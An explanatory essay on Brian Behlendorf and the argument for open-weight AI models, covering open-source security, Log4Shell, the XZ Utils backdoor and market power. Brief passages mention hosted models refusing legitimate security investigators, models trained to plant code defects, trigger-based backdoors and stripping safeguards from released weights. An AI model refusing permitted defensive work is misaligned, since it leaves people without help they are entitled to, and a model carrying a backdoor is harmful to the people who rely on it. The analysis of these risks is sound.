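# Brian Behlendorf's case for open-weight AI models

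## Who Brian Behlendorf is and what he has said about open AI

Brian Behlendorf (born 1973) is an American technologist who helped create the Apache web server, a program that came to run much of the early web. He has since spent most of his career in companies and nonprofits built around open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and share. He has also served as Chief AI Strategist of the Linux Foundation, the industry-funded nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. These roles associate him with a prominent argument in AI policy that the lessons of Apache and Linux also apply to AI models anyone can download. Its advocates claim that public scrutiny makes such models more secure, that their spread keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and that broad access serves innovation and accountability.

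Behlendorf has said little about AI in public, so it is less clear than his job title suggests how much of this argument is his own. He signed one statement about AI, and the Linux Foundation published the fullest versions of the case without mentioning him.

### What "open" means for an AI model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. The practical difference is clearest in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model without asking for permission.

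Open-source AI is a stricter term for models released with the weights, code, data information and licence that people need to study, change and share them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a standards body that Behlendorf helped to start, released a formal definition in October 2024, but people still use the term loosely. In a talk summarised in OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Gabriel Toscano of Duke University described many models "claiming to be 'open'" with little consistency in what the word meant. For example, InfoQ's *Zemlin at Open Source Summit EU* (2025) calls gpt-oss OpenAI's "first open-source model", although OpenAI released the weights but not the training data. The Linux Foundation has its own scheme for grading such partial releases, the Model Openness Framework. Most of the policy argument concerns open weights, even where people write "open source".

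### From Apache to an AI post

Behlendorf made his reputation with Apache, which he and a handful of other programmers started in 1995. He was president of the Apache Software Foundation for three years after it was incorporated in 1999. That same year he co-founded CollabNet, which sold the tools and working methods of open-source projects to large companies, and he was its chief technology officer for about eight years.

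The Linux Foundation hired him in 2016 to run Hyperledger, a project that builds blockchains (databases that several organisations keep jointly) without a cryptocurrency. In October 2021 he became general manager of the Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation project to make open-source code safer. He became its chief technology officer in 2023. He has since left that job, which is the one most directly relevant to the claim that openness improves security.

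His AI role is harder to date. Around December 2023 the OpenWallet Foundation, a Linux Foundation project for digital identity wallets, named him chief technology officer and said he would "continue to advise the Linux Foundation on its AI strategy", so he was already advising on AI by then. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Brian Behlendorf*, gives his title as Chief AI Strategist and lists him on the board of the Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser. He has since left that board, so the profile is poor evidence that he still holds the AI post. His OpenWallet job is uncertain too. In September, the OpenWallet Foundation (2026) announced that it would move into another Linux Foundation body under Daniela Barbosa on 1 January 2027, without mentioning him.

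He joined Mozilla's board in 2003. The foundation still listed him as a director in April 2025, but Mozilla's *Board* now lists him as a former member, and the July 2026 board list does not include him. He joined the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, in 2013 and appears to still be on it. EFF listed him as vice chair in April 2026.

### His own words

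Behlendorf gave a keynote on security in 2023, but there is no known talk, essay or interview in which he argues at length for open AI models. He may have done so on a conference panel that few people recorded or wrote up. For now, readers can learn how he reasons about openness only from what he has said about other technology.

The most useful example is TWiT's *FLOSS Weekly 697 Transcript*, an interview about the decentralised web from September 2022, nearly three months before the release of ChatGPT. Doc Searls, one of the hosts, asked about Behlendorf's phrase "minimum viable centralization" and what still had to be centralised in a network. Behlendorf replied that decentralisation is a direction rather than one of two categories, and that moving further in that direction tends to bring better outcomes, but some coordination usually has to remain.

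Behlendorf used the domain name system, which turns names such as walmart.com into network addresses, as his example. In his view, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, has kept it alive by trying to do as little as possible. ICANN maintains a consistent database across the root servers and provides a process for settling disputes over who owns a name. Behlendorf thought open-source foundations had the same modest job, and that they are held to it by the right to fork, which means to copy a project and develop it independently of its makers. Anyone with a better idea for an operating-system kernel than Linus Torvalds can start from Linux and take it in a different direction. He said this possibility had limited centralisation in open source "in a really positive way".

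The part of the wider argument most fairly credited to Behlendorf is that the possibility of a fork limits the power of the people in charge of a project. This holds even if hardly anybody reads the source code, as long as somebody capable could copy it and start a separate project. He did not apply the point to AI or address whether downloading a model gives its users a comparable way to leave.

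The same interview shows that he does not favour every decentralised technology. He liked the idea of payments without central banks, but when he read the paper that introduced Bitcoin, he hoped the system would fail because its way of agreeing on transactions burns energy "as a proxy for political power". It would be a stretch to infer his position on AI from this. But he evidently counts the harms of a decentralised system against it, and a defender of open weights who reasoned that way would have to count the harms of open weights too.

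### What he signed

Behlendorf's clearest public commitment on AI was signing Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which is undated but probably appeared on 31 October 2023. He is 22nd on a list of signatories that eventually had 1,821 names, and his affiliation is given as "Linux Foundation". He was also on the Mozilla Foundation's board at the time.

The signatories first concede that openly available models carry risks, since malicious actors can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They reply that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". The first point is correct, but it doesn't establish which kind of model is worse. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second point, which the signatories base on what "we have seen time and time again", without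 naming a case.

They then set out three aims for a range of open approaches:

- to speed up understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms through independent research and shared knowledge
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems
- to lower the barriers for new entrants that focus on responsible AI

They warn that a rush towards "the wrong kind" of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. Their second aim is better-equipped regulators, so the warning is not a case against regulating AI.

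The signatories include the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, none of whom is an obvious ally of the technology industry. Others come from Mistral, Meta and Hugging Face, which build or distribute open-weight models. Such a mixed group could agree only on something general, and the signatories acknowledge "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". The text never mentions weights, Linux or Apache. By signing, Behlendorf therefore endorsed the view that openness helps safety, but not the release of any particular model or the view that software history settles the matter.

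### What the Linux Foundation published

Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, makes its case in public. In December 2023, he told an AI conference the foundation hosted in San Jose that "just like the internet, generative AI was built on open technology" (SiliconANGLE, *As enterprises adopt AI, open-source leaders worry about regulatory and proprietary issues*, 2023). He returned to the theme in Amsterdam in August 2025, citing research that put the value of open-source software to companies at about $9 trillion. InfoQ noted that the economist behind that figure had since joined the foundation as an adviser.

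The argument became more urgent in 2026, when Washington began seriously considering controls on AI. Kevin Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed he co-wrote that was online by June, listed the moves that worried him: a new executive order on reviewing AI models, a further proposal in Congress, possible government stakes in leading AI companies, and an order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. None of these, as he describes them, restricted open weights, but Xu and his co-author feared that later measures might, either by design or as a side effect. They expected rivalry with China to be the pretext, since American startups were already building on Chinese open models, and they argued that limits at home would only push other countries towards those models. The op-ed is advocacy, and Interconnects, the newsletter that published it, signed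 the industry letter that followed.

That letter is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026 and eventually signed by about 270 organisations, including the Linux Foundation. It opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. The signatories write that open-source software now supports most of the internet and that the United States "faces a similar choice" with AI. They give three reasons to choose open weights. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for routine work. Competition spreads from model developers to chips, cloud services and applications. And customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single supplier.

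The signatories make their security argument separately from those three points, after acknowledging that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control weights after releasing them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few single points of failure. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and want targeted laws to deal with unlawful copying.

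Three days later, the Linux Foundation published *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), a blog post that repeats the letter's three reasons, often nearly word for word. The differences are small, but most make the case for openness sound stronger. The post changes the letter's claim that open-source software showed transparency "can be" more secure than obscurity to "has repeatedly proven" so. It also drops "or reverse" from the letter's admission that modified models are difficult to trace or reverse, which was the more serious half of the admission. But the foundation also states that "openness alone does not guarantee trust" and that AI still needs testing, safeguards and human oversight.

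The post's one piece of recent evidence is a cyberattack disclosed by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. By the foundation's account, Hugging Face's defenders could not respond with closed models and had to use open ones. This is a good reason for defenders to have a capable model under their own control, but it is much weaker evidence about the net effect of public release, because attackers can download the same model.

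Both documents involve commercial interests. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and they gain if thousands of organisations run their own models. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the machines. Companies such as Notion and Zendesk build products on top of models and want them cheap, while Meta and Mistral release open weights themselves. The Linux Foundation post also announces a security alliance with Nvidia and praises a new Nvidia tool by name. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, also signed the letter, which is evidence against reading it as simply an attack by open developers on closed ones. Still, 270 signatures from an industry that mostly buys, hosts or supplies open models are weak evidence that the risks are manageable. The quotation in the post is from Zemlin, the post does not mention Behlendorf, and the letter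 lists only organisations.

### The argument in steps

Put together from all these sources, the case runs as follows.

1. Open-source software became infrastructure on which the whole economy depends. This step rests on what the Linux Foundation published: it reports open-source components in 76 to 99 percent of commercial codebases. Behlendorf's career illustrates the point, but he is not the source for it here.

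2. Open source succeeded because anyone could inspect and repair the code, and because anyone could fork it. The Linux Foundation makes the point about inspection, and Behlendorf signed a general version of it in the Mozilla statement. The point about forking is in his own words, from 2022.

3. Open-weight models resemble open-source software in the ways that matter, since people can examine, modify and run them. The July 2026 letter and blog post draw this comparison outright, and so do Xu and his co-author in their op-ed. The statement Behlendorf signed comes near it by generalising about "technology", and he has no developed argument of his own on record. Everything after this step depends on it.

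4. Open models will therefore be more secure, keep power from concentrating, and widen both innovation and public oversight. Behlendorf signed a broad version of all three claims. The detailed reasoning about attackers, suppliers and prices belongs to the Linux Foundation and its fellow signatories.

5. Governments should therefore leave the release of open weights unrestricted, aim their rules at demonstrated harms, and pay for shared computing power and testing tools. This programme comes from the July 2026 documents, with the request for public investment in the letter alone. Behlendorf put his name only to the milder warning against rushing into the wrong kind of regulation.

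## Whether public scrutiny makes AI models more secure

Security is the part of the argument closest to Behlendorf's own work. The statement he signed in 2023 says that public scrutiny makes technology safer, but he was more guarded in his talks and articles about open-source code from the same period. He repeatedly complained that too few people review the code, that nobody wants to pay them to do it, and that users often ignore the resulting fixes.

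### The many-eyes claim

In the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux worked so well even though a loose group of programmers was building it in public. He wrote in *Release Early, Release Often* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this idea Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds. In a longer, more careful version, he wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and someone will find the fix obvious. Each additional user strains the program in a new way, and each co-developer brings different skills, so a bug that baffles one person may look easy to another.

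Torvalds objected to Raymond's first wording, which had the same person finding and understanding a problem. In his experience, one person finds it and somebody else understands it, and he thought finding it was the bigger challenge. Raymond accepted the correction but maintained that both usually happen fast.

The slogan leaves out an important condition, which is that people must actually be testing and working on the program. Raymond was describing such people, and his main example, Linux, had an unusual number of them. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation acknowledged this when he asked why damaging flaws kept turning up in open-source code if the law was true. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," he said, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015). His foundation was much less candid in its 2026 post, which treats the security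 benefits of transparency as repeatedly proven.

Behlendorf made a similar correction in February 2023 at FOSDEM, a European open-source conference. Behlendorf (2023) argued that the slogan should have been about "eyeballs per line of code", and that even the best-funded projects don't have enough of them. He added that forks make the shortage worse because they divide the reviewers. This is in tension with his praise of forking five months earlier, because the freedom to fork that keeps a project's leaders in check also leaves fewer reviewers for each version.

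### What he learned from Log4Shell

Behlendorf's main example was Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to record events. Log4j is a project of the Apache Software Foundation, where he had once been president. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reconstructed the flaw's history in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). In 2013 the Log4j team accepted an outside contribution that let the library look up data elsewhere while writing a log. Log4j also acted on instructions inside the text it recorded, so an attacker who got the right string into a log could take control of the machine.

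The code was public for eight years before an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. Somebody else then disclosed it before a fix was ready.

According to Behlendorf, the company that contributed the feature didn't stay to maintain it. Few people used it or reported bugs in it, and the remaining developers maintained the core of the library diligently but left the feature alone. In VentureBeat's *Open source security leader Brian Behlendorf discusses the impact of Log4j*, he said there was no reason to believe that anyone scrutinises proprietary code more thoroughly. Programmers get little reward for rereading old code, just as scientists get little for repeating old experiments. Log4Shell is therefore poor evidence that secrecy makes software safer, but it does show that code can be public for years without anyone qualified reading it closely.

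Behlendorf proposed paying for independent code reviews. He estimated at FOSDEM that a review of Log4j would have cost $50,000 to $100,000 and found the flaws, and that a similar sum would have paid for the fixes and an orderly disclosure. Estimates of the damage had run into the billions. He thought that with $40 million a year, the industry could review and repair 200 critical projects and have a better than even chance of preventing the next such crisis. These figures are rough. In written testimony to a congressional committee for OpenSSF (2022), he had put the average review at $150,000 to $250,000, which would use up most or all of the $40 million before any repairs. He also acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. Log4j already had almost 8,000 automated tests, as he noted in the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Foundations Must Work Together to Prevent the Next Log4Shell Scramble* (2021),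 and none of them caught the problem.

The testimony also backed three technical remedies, and they would have helped with Log4Shell to very different degrees:

- Component lists, or software bills of materials, record what a program contains. They would have helped a great deal with the response, since many organisations could not tell where they were running Log4j.
- Digital signatures on code show that a file is the one its developer released. They would have made no difference, because the flawed version was the genuine one.
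- Memory-safe languages rule out a whole class of programming errors. Java, the language of Log4j, is already one of them.

Behlendorf told the committee that none of his proposals would do much on its own. Paid review, the one aimed most directly at flaws like this, follows the many-eyes claim but adds funding for the reviewers.

### His 2023 predictions and the XZ Utils backdoor

Behlendorf turned to AI in "Fighting the Next War", a keynote he gave in Seattle on 1 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the abstract, which Bly (2023) published for OpenSSF, AI might write uncannily convincing phishing messages or flood open-source projects with contributions that contain backdoors, which are hidden ways into the software.

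According to a summary by GitGuardian (2023), a security company with an employee in the audience, Behlendorf began with the early internet, when governments and armed forces regarded cryptography as their own domain and application developers were discouraged from using it. Some of the resulting weaknesses still existed. He wanted his audience to assume that difficult attacks get easier, that somebody will eventually do whatever "no one would do" and then automate it, and that every bug can be found and exploited given time. He also predicted that people would train AI models to introduce defects into the code they write, and would use AI to clog the process for urgent fixes.

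A serious backdoor did turn up the following year, though apparently without AI. It was in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. According to DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), an account named JiaT75 had contributed to the project since 2022, and a group of other accounts pressured the original maintainer into making JiaT75 a maintainer too. Two releases then contained code that let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected machines.

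Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on some of his systems were using too much processing power. He traced the cause to a backdoor, which he reported on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) called the discovery "pretty much" accidental. Freund found the backdoor weeks before it would have gone into Debian and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux.

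So Behlendorf was right about malicious contributors but, on this evidence, early about AI-driven attacks. The XZ campaign was under way before he spoke, and it relied on patience and social pressure. It may not have been unique, since *Backdoors are an everyone problem* reports that the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used JavaScript projects, intercepted a similar takeover attempt. But *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*, which Moody wrote after the XZ attack, still treated AI-driven attacks of this kind as something that could happen.

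Both sides of the openness debate can cite the XZ case. Freund could trace a slow login to its source because the code was open; the user of a closed product could only have complained to the vendor. But part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged release files, so a careful reader of the public source repository would have missed it. A user who noticed an odd symptom caught the attack after it had passed review. That fits Raymond's point about the variety of users better than it fits the popular picture of volunteers reading code.

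### Finding a fault in a model

Open-weight models can match even this mixed record only if outsiders can find their faults, fix them and get the fixes into use. Each step is harder for models than for code.

A programmer can read the code of the Log4j lookup feature to see what it does. A model's weights are numbers, none of which is a rule that somebody wrote, but outsiders can still test the model's behaviour. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, think the many-eyes analogy holds to that extent. Researchers anywhere can attack an open model, look for biased or dangerous answers and publish what they find, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who gets access and how much.

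But they also point out that people can see a fault without being able to explain it. If a model overuses the word "delve", the reason may be the Nigerian English in its training text, and outsiders who don't have that text can only guess.

Access to a model's weights lets people examine its internal activity while it runs, which a hosted service usually doesn't allow. This is useful, and releasing weights lets many more people work on the problem, but examining that activity reveals much less than reading source code does. Nobel and colleagues compare an open-weight model to a cake, which nobody can take apart to identify every ingredient and exactly how the baker made it.

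Behlendorf's prediction about corrupted models concerns deliberate sabotage, which is even harder to find. Freund had a slow login to investigate and could trace it to code, but a model with a backdoor may behave normally until it receives the right trigger, which a tester would have to guess.

The number of reviewers per model also matters. People fine-tune a popular open-weight model into many versions, and a thorough test of the original is only partial evidence about the versions they run.

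### Fixing it

Flaws in AI models are often harder to fix than to find, the reverse of what Torvalds thought about software bugs. Anyone can discover that a model gives dangerous advice by asking it the right question, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer has to train the model further, or train a new one, and then check that the change hasn't damaged something else.

Outsiders have even fewer options. In open-source software, anyone who finds a flaw can send the project a correction, and all users benefit once the maintainers accept it. Nobel and his co-authors argue that open-weight models have no real equivalent, because contributors cannot confidently predict how a proposed change will affect the model. To fix a deep flaw, a business using the model may have to ask the original developer for help, much as it would with a closed product.

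This may be slightly too pessimistic. The business can still fine-tune its own copy or put a filter around it without anyone's permission, and that may be enough for a narrow problem. The same freedom also lets people train the safeguards out of released weights.

### Getting the fix adopted

The precedent from software is discouraging, because fixes have spread slowly even when everyone wanted them. After Log4Shell, one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board still expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to stay in use for years, "perhaps a decade or longer". In his FOSDEM talk, Behlendorf described how the security company Trellix found 61,000 open-source projects that used a Python component unsafely and sent each one a ready-made correction. About six weeks later, he said, roughly 1,000 projects, or fewer than 2 percent, had accepted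 it.

He thought this was a problem of culture and incentives, and that the way to solve it was to offer rewards first, then make the secure option the default, and only then penalise the stragglers. He credited this sequence with moving the web to encrypted connections. By his figures, early incentives got about 15 percent of traffic encrypted, and a free service that automated the work raised this to about 75 percent. Browser makers then got most of the rest encrypted by making unencrypted sites harder to visit.

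But the two cases differ in who suffers from the fault. A hospital running flawed Log4j is itself the potential victim of an attack. It may be slow to install the patch, because it is short of staff or doesn't know the library is there, but it wants the patch, and easier updates will help. Suppose instead that somebody uses an open-weight model to write malicious code, and the developer discovers that the model is too willing to help and releases a version that refuses. For that user, the old version works well and the new one is worse. The victims are other people, who have no say in which version the attacker runs. No reward or convenient default will persuade the attacker to update, and no intermediary like a browser maker stands between attackers and their own computers.

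The analogy does work for faults that hurt the person running the model. If an open-weight model leaks a company's data or inserts errors into the company's code, the company has a strong reason to replace it. The analogy fails for misuse, which is the main worry of people who want to restrict open weights.

The developer of a closed model can change it for every customer at once, or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded weights, nobody can recall every copy, and the signatories of the July 2026 letter concede that developers lose control at that point. Behlendorf did not apply his 2023 assumptions to this case, but they strengthen the concern. If every weakness gets exploited in time, it matters a great deal whether anyone can still withdraw the flawed model. The danger from an old model may well fall as defences improve, provided the defenders have good tools of their own.

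### Defenders who run their own models

The strongest recent evidence for giving defenders open models comes from an attack on Hugging Face. The company disclosed in July 2026 that an attacker had used AI agents against it, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first real examples of its kind.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team had to give a model large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code to work out what the attacker had done. The hosted models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the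 company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the problem it describes is real and weakens the assumption that restrictions mostly inconvenience attackers. Developers could address it without releasing the weights publicly. They could give vetted security teams a hosted model with looser limits, which would deal with the blocked requests, or license the weights to them privately, which would also let them keep sensitive data in-house. Small organisations would probably be the last to get such arrangements, which is still an argument for a model that anyone can download.

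The incident does not settle the larger dispute because Hugging Face does not know which model the attacker used. If it was a hosted model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed, keeping the weights closed did not prevent the attack. If it was an open-weight model without restrictions, open release helped both the attacker and the defenders.

AI also affects the many-eyes claim for ordinary software. In his interview about Log4j, Behlendorf doubted that the automated tools of the time would have caught the flaw, because spotting a bad design takes "almost an AI-level degree of awareness" of what a program is for. He also complained that the tools raised too many false alarms. That complaint was out of date by March 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said maintainers of core open-source projects were all receiving AI-generated reports of real flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's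 *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026). Christopher Robinson, who now has Behlendorf's old job as OpenSSF's chief technology officer, said AI tools could find hundreds of vulnerabilities across popular projects in minutes.

This does much to relieve the shortage of reviewers per line of code, and it helps open-source software as long as defenders find the flaws first. It is much weaker support for open weights, because a closed model can read public code as well as an open one can. The article's example of a company supplying such tools is Anthropic, whose leading models are closed. Open weights could still matter to volunteer projects that can't afford a commercial service. In the same interview, Behlendorf had named cost as an obstacle to using AI coding tools.

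Someone still has to confirm each report, write or check a correction, and release it. Robinson described "exponentially more traffic" for maintainers, and OpenSSF was setting up a programme to give them access to the same tools. Behlendorf had predicted in 2023 that people would use AI to obstruct urgent fixes. Enough accurate reports sent in good faith can have much the same effect. They also put more pressure on maintainers to accept help from strangers, which is how JiaT75 got control of XZ Utils.

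## Whether open weights keep power from concentrating in a few companies

Behlendorf helped build the Apache web server, the standard example of open source limiting the power of large companies. In the mid-1990s, Netscape and Microsoft both wanted to control the software that runs websites. Apache, a free program that a few webmasters had assembled from their own bug fixes, became more popular than either company's product.

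### How Apache kept the web from a single vendor

In 1994 most webmasters used a free server program from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Its developer, Rob McCool, left for Netscape that year, and the remaining staff couldn't keep up with the fixes that users sent in. Behlendorf, who ran the website of *Wired* magazine, had written a fix himself because the program couldn't check passwords on the scale he needed. He and other webmasters swapped patches by email, agreed in February 1995 to combine them, and announced Apache in April. Netscape's basic server cost $1,495 and its online commerce version cost $5,000, according to MacManus's *1995*.

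In *Open Source as a Business Strategy*, Behlendorf (1999) called the Apache project "more an act of self-preservation" than an attempt to build a great web server. Twenty years later, he gave more weight to ideals. He told Haff (2019), in *Hyperledger's Brian Behlendorf on starting Apache, foundations, and blockchain*, that improving the NCSA program was easier and cheaper than buying Netscape's, but also that the founders thought of web servers as printing presses. They wanted servers to stay "in the hands of the people" and feared that one vendor would dominate the web, as Microsoft dominated the desktop. These ideals were probably not just hindsight, since Behlendorf had already written in 1999 that many of the founders wanted HTTP, the web's basic protocol, to remain common to all.

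Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers, found Apache on 29 percent of sites in April 1996, ahead of the NCSA program. *Apache Server Still the King* (Lewell 1998) reported that its share had reached 50.34 percent by January 1998. Behlendorf told Haff it had about 70 percent that year, which is too high. Microsoft's server had overtaken Netscape's by April 1997, but MacManus thinks it was never a true competitor to Apache because Microsoft was selling to large businesses.

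Apache's market share helped its developers win a dispute with AOL, then a major internet provider. In December 1996, when Apache ran about 40 percent of web servers, AOL's systems began refusing pages from sites that used the newest version of Apache, because AOL's engineers had misread the new HTTP standard. By Behlendorf's account, Apache's developers were sure they had followed the standard, so they left the software's default behaviour alone and took the dispute to the press. AOL then fixed its software.

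Apache no longer dominates. Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) put it at 11.5 percent of sites, behind nginx, another open-source server, at 20.4 percent. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for its customers, leads among the million busiest sites with 28.3 percent. Open source kept any one vendor from controlling web server software, but much of the web still came to depend on one company's service.

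### Why it worked

Contributing to Apache took little extra work because the webmasters had already written the fixes for their own sites. Pooling the fixes saved everyone from reapplying them to each new version. Behlendorf estimated that maintaining even a planned project of moderate complexity would take the equivalent of almost three full-time people.

The webmasters also had the right to fork. Apache was a fork of the NCSA program, whose licence let people do almost anything with the code if they gave credit.

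No company controlled Apache, as IBM found when it wanted to join the project in 1998. Hardly anyone outside IBM used the company's own web server, and Microsoft was gaining among the large businesses that IBM wanted as customers. According to Salon's *How Big Blue fell for Linux*, Behlendorf was wary of a takeover. IBM agreed to follow the group's rules, and one of its engineers, Bill Stoddard, reviewed his colleagues' patches and submitted them for the group to accept or reject. The developers formed a nonprofit foundation the next year, partly because the volunteers could have lost their homes in a patent lawsuit.

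The companies involved made their money elsewhere. IBM, for example, wanted to sell support and business software that ran on top of a web server. Behlendorf described such shared layers to Haff as "table stakes", meaning that every firm in an industry needs them and that firms can build them more cheaply together.

### Who can afford to continue a model

An open-weight model is as easy to copy as the NCSA web server was, but harder to surpass. Apache's founders could take over the abandoned server and improve on it in their spare time. People who take over an abandoned model can fine-tune it, but somebody has to pay for a new training run to produce a real successor.

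Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) write in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, huge datasets and a strong engineering team. Running a large model also takes costly hardware, whereas an ordinary computer could run Apache. They point out that well-funded private companies trained all of the strongest and most-used open models. In May 2025, one of Meta's small Llama models had about 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for the fully open OLMo 2.

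Participation has widened in other ways. Hugging Face (2026) reports that industry's share of model development on its platform fell from around 70 percent before 2022 to about 37 percent in 2025, while independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 to 39 percent. Much of this work presumably adapts models that companies trained, so developers would still depend on those companies for new models.

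This weakens the argument that is most clearly Behlendorf's own, that the possibility of a fork restrains the people in charge of a project. A threat to leave does little to restrain them if those who leave can't keep up. If Meta or a Chinese developer stops releasing weights, its users keep the last version, but they have no say over the next one and nothing like Stoddard's patches to contribute. Tan and colleagues note that Meta could also attach stricter terms to future models.

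Their remedy is to train and run models with public money, under the control of institutions accountable to the public. This is feasible on some scale. A Swiss public consortium has trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It is much less certain that governments would keep paying as the cost of a competitive model rises.

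### When a release pays

Sceptics of the Apache analogy think openness contributed less to the outcome than its advocates believe. InfoWorld's *How much will openness matter to AI?* argues that open source wins where companies all depend on a technology but see no advantage in competing over it. Google, Facebook and Amazon could share the upkeep of Linux because a better operating system wouldn't have won them customers. On this view, AI companies will share basic models and compete on specialised agents and exclusive data. The argument is harder to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the model is still most of what they sell.

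*Open Weight Durability*, a blog post from September 2026, is more pessimistic about the companies that do release weights. It attributes their releases to heavy investment in AI, the prestige of openness, light regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead, and the post predicts that a Chinese lab that overtook the American leaders would also keep its weights private. One company's behavior is weak evidence for that prediction, but a company in the lead has a clear incentive to withhold its weights.

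Behlendorf's 1999 chapter helps to identify which companies have a lasting reason to release open-weight models. He imagined a company that earned 40 percent of its revenue from a database and the rest from support, consulting and add-on tools. If giving the database away doubled the number of users, and each user still bought the same amount of everything else, total revenue would rise by 20 percent. Releasing models could similarly increase Nvidia's revenue from chips or Amazon's from cloud services, and Amazon has released an open-weight model called Ergo. A company that sells little besides access to its models would not benefit in this way, but it may still release a weaker model for publicity as long as customers keep paying for the stronger one.

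### Prices and a way out

An open model can limit the power of the company with the best model, even if it isn't the best itself, as long as it is good enough that customers could switch to it. Any company can host an open model, so the hosts compete and push the price down towards the cost of computing. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied this on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. They found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and that the best open models usually matched their performance within months.

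Yet closed models still accounted for 80 percent of use, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process), and over 95 percent of revenue. Customers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. According to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, this figure extrapolates from less than 1 percent of the market and leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle considers a valid reason to stay. Nagle is also the Linux Foundation's chief economist. But if the basic finding is right, cheaper open models have not yet done much to stop closed developers from charging high prices.

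Behlendorf wrote in 1999 that a sensible business shouldn't depend on one vendor for essential services, and that freedom to choose means little unless the customer can afford to switch. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, applies much the same test to AI in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He thinks power is moving to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. He advises developers to use open harnesses, store accumulated data in portable formats and keep an open model ready even if they mainly use a closed one.

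Openness in that surrounding software could help even if the best models stay closed. Tim O'Reilly, whose company published Behlendorf's chapter, attributes Apache's success to its modular design, which let anyone add a feature without permission. He sees a similar opportunity in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A body under the Linux Foundation now manages it. Shared standards like this let a customer replace one model with another without rebuilding everything around it.

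But open protocols don't guarantee an open market. *MCP in Practice*, by Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, examined 2,874 MCP servers, the programs that connect applications to outside services, and found that the top ten had 45.7 percent of the "stars" that programmers use to bookmark projects. Stars are a crude measure of use, but the AOL dispute points to a deeper problem, because AOL misread HTTP even though it was already an open standard. AOL corrected the mistake because a widely used program followed the standard and its developers refused to give in. The Apache precedent therefore supports open protocols most strongly where popular open software also implements them.

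### How far behind open models are

By late 2026, open models were close enough to the best closed ones to be a realistic alternative for many tasks. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index of model capability and cost 60 percent as much. The top four models were closed and the next four open. Using data on how long a task a model can complete, Mozilla also estimated that open models reached the same level about 4.4 months after closed ones.

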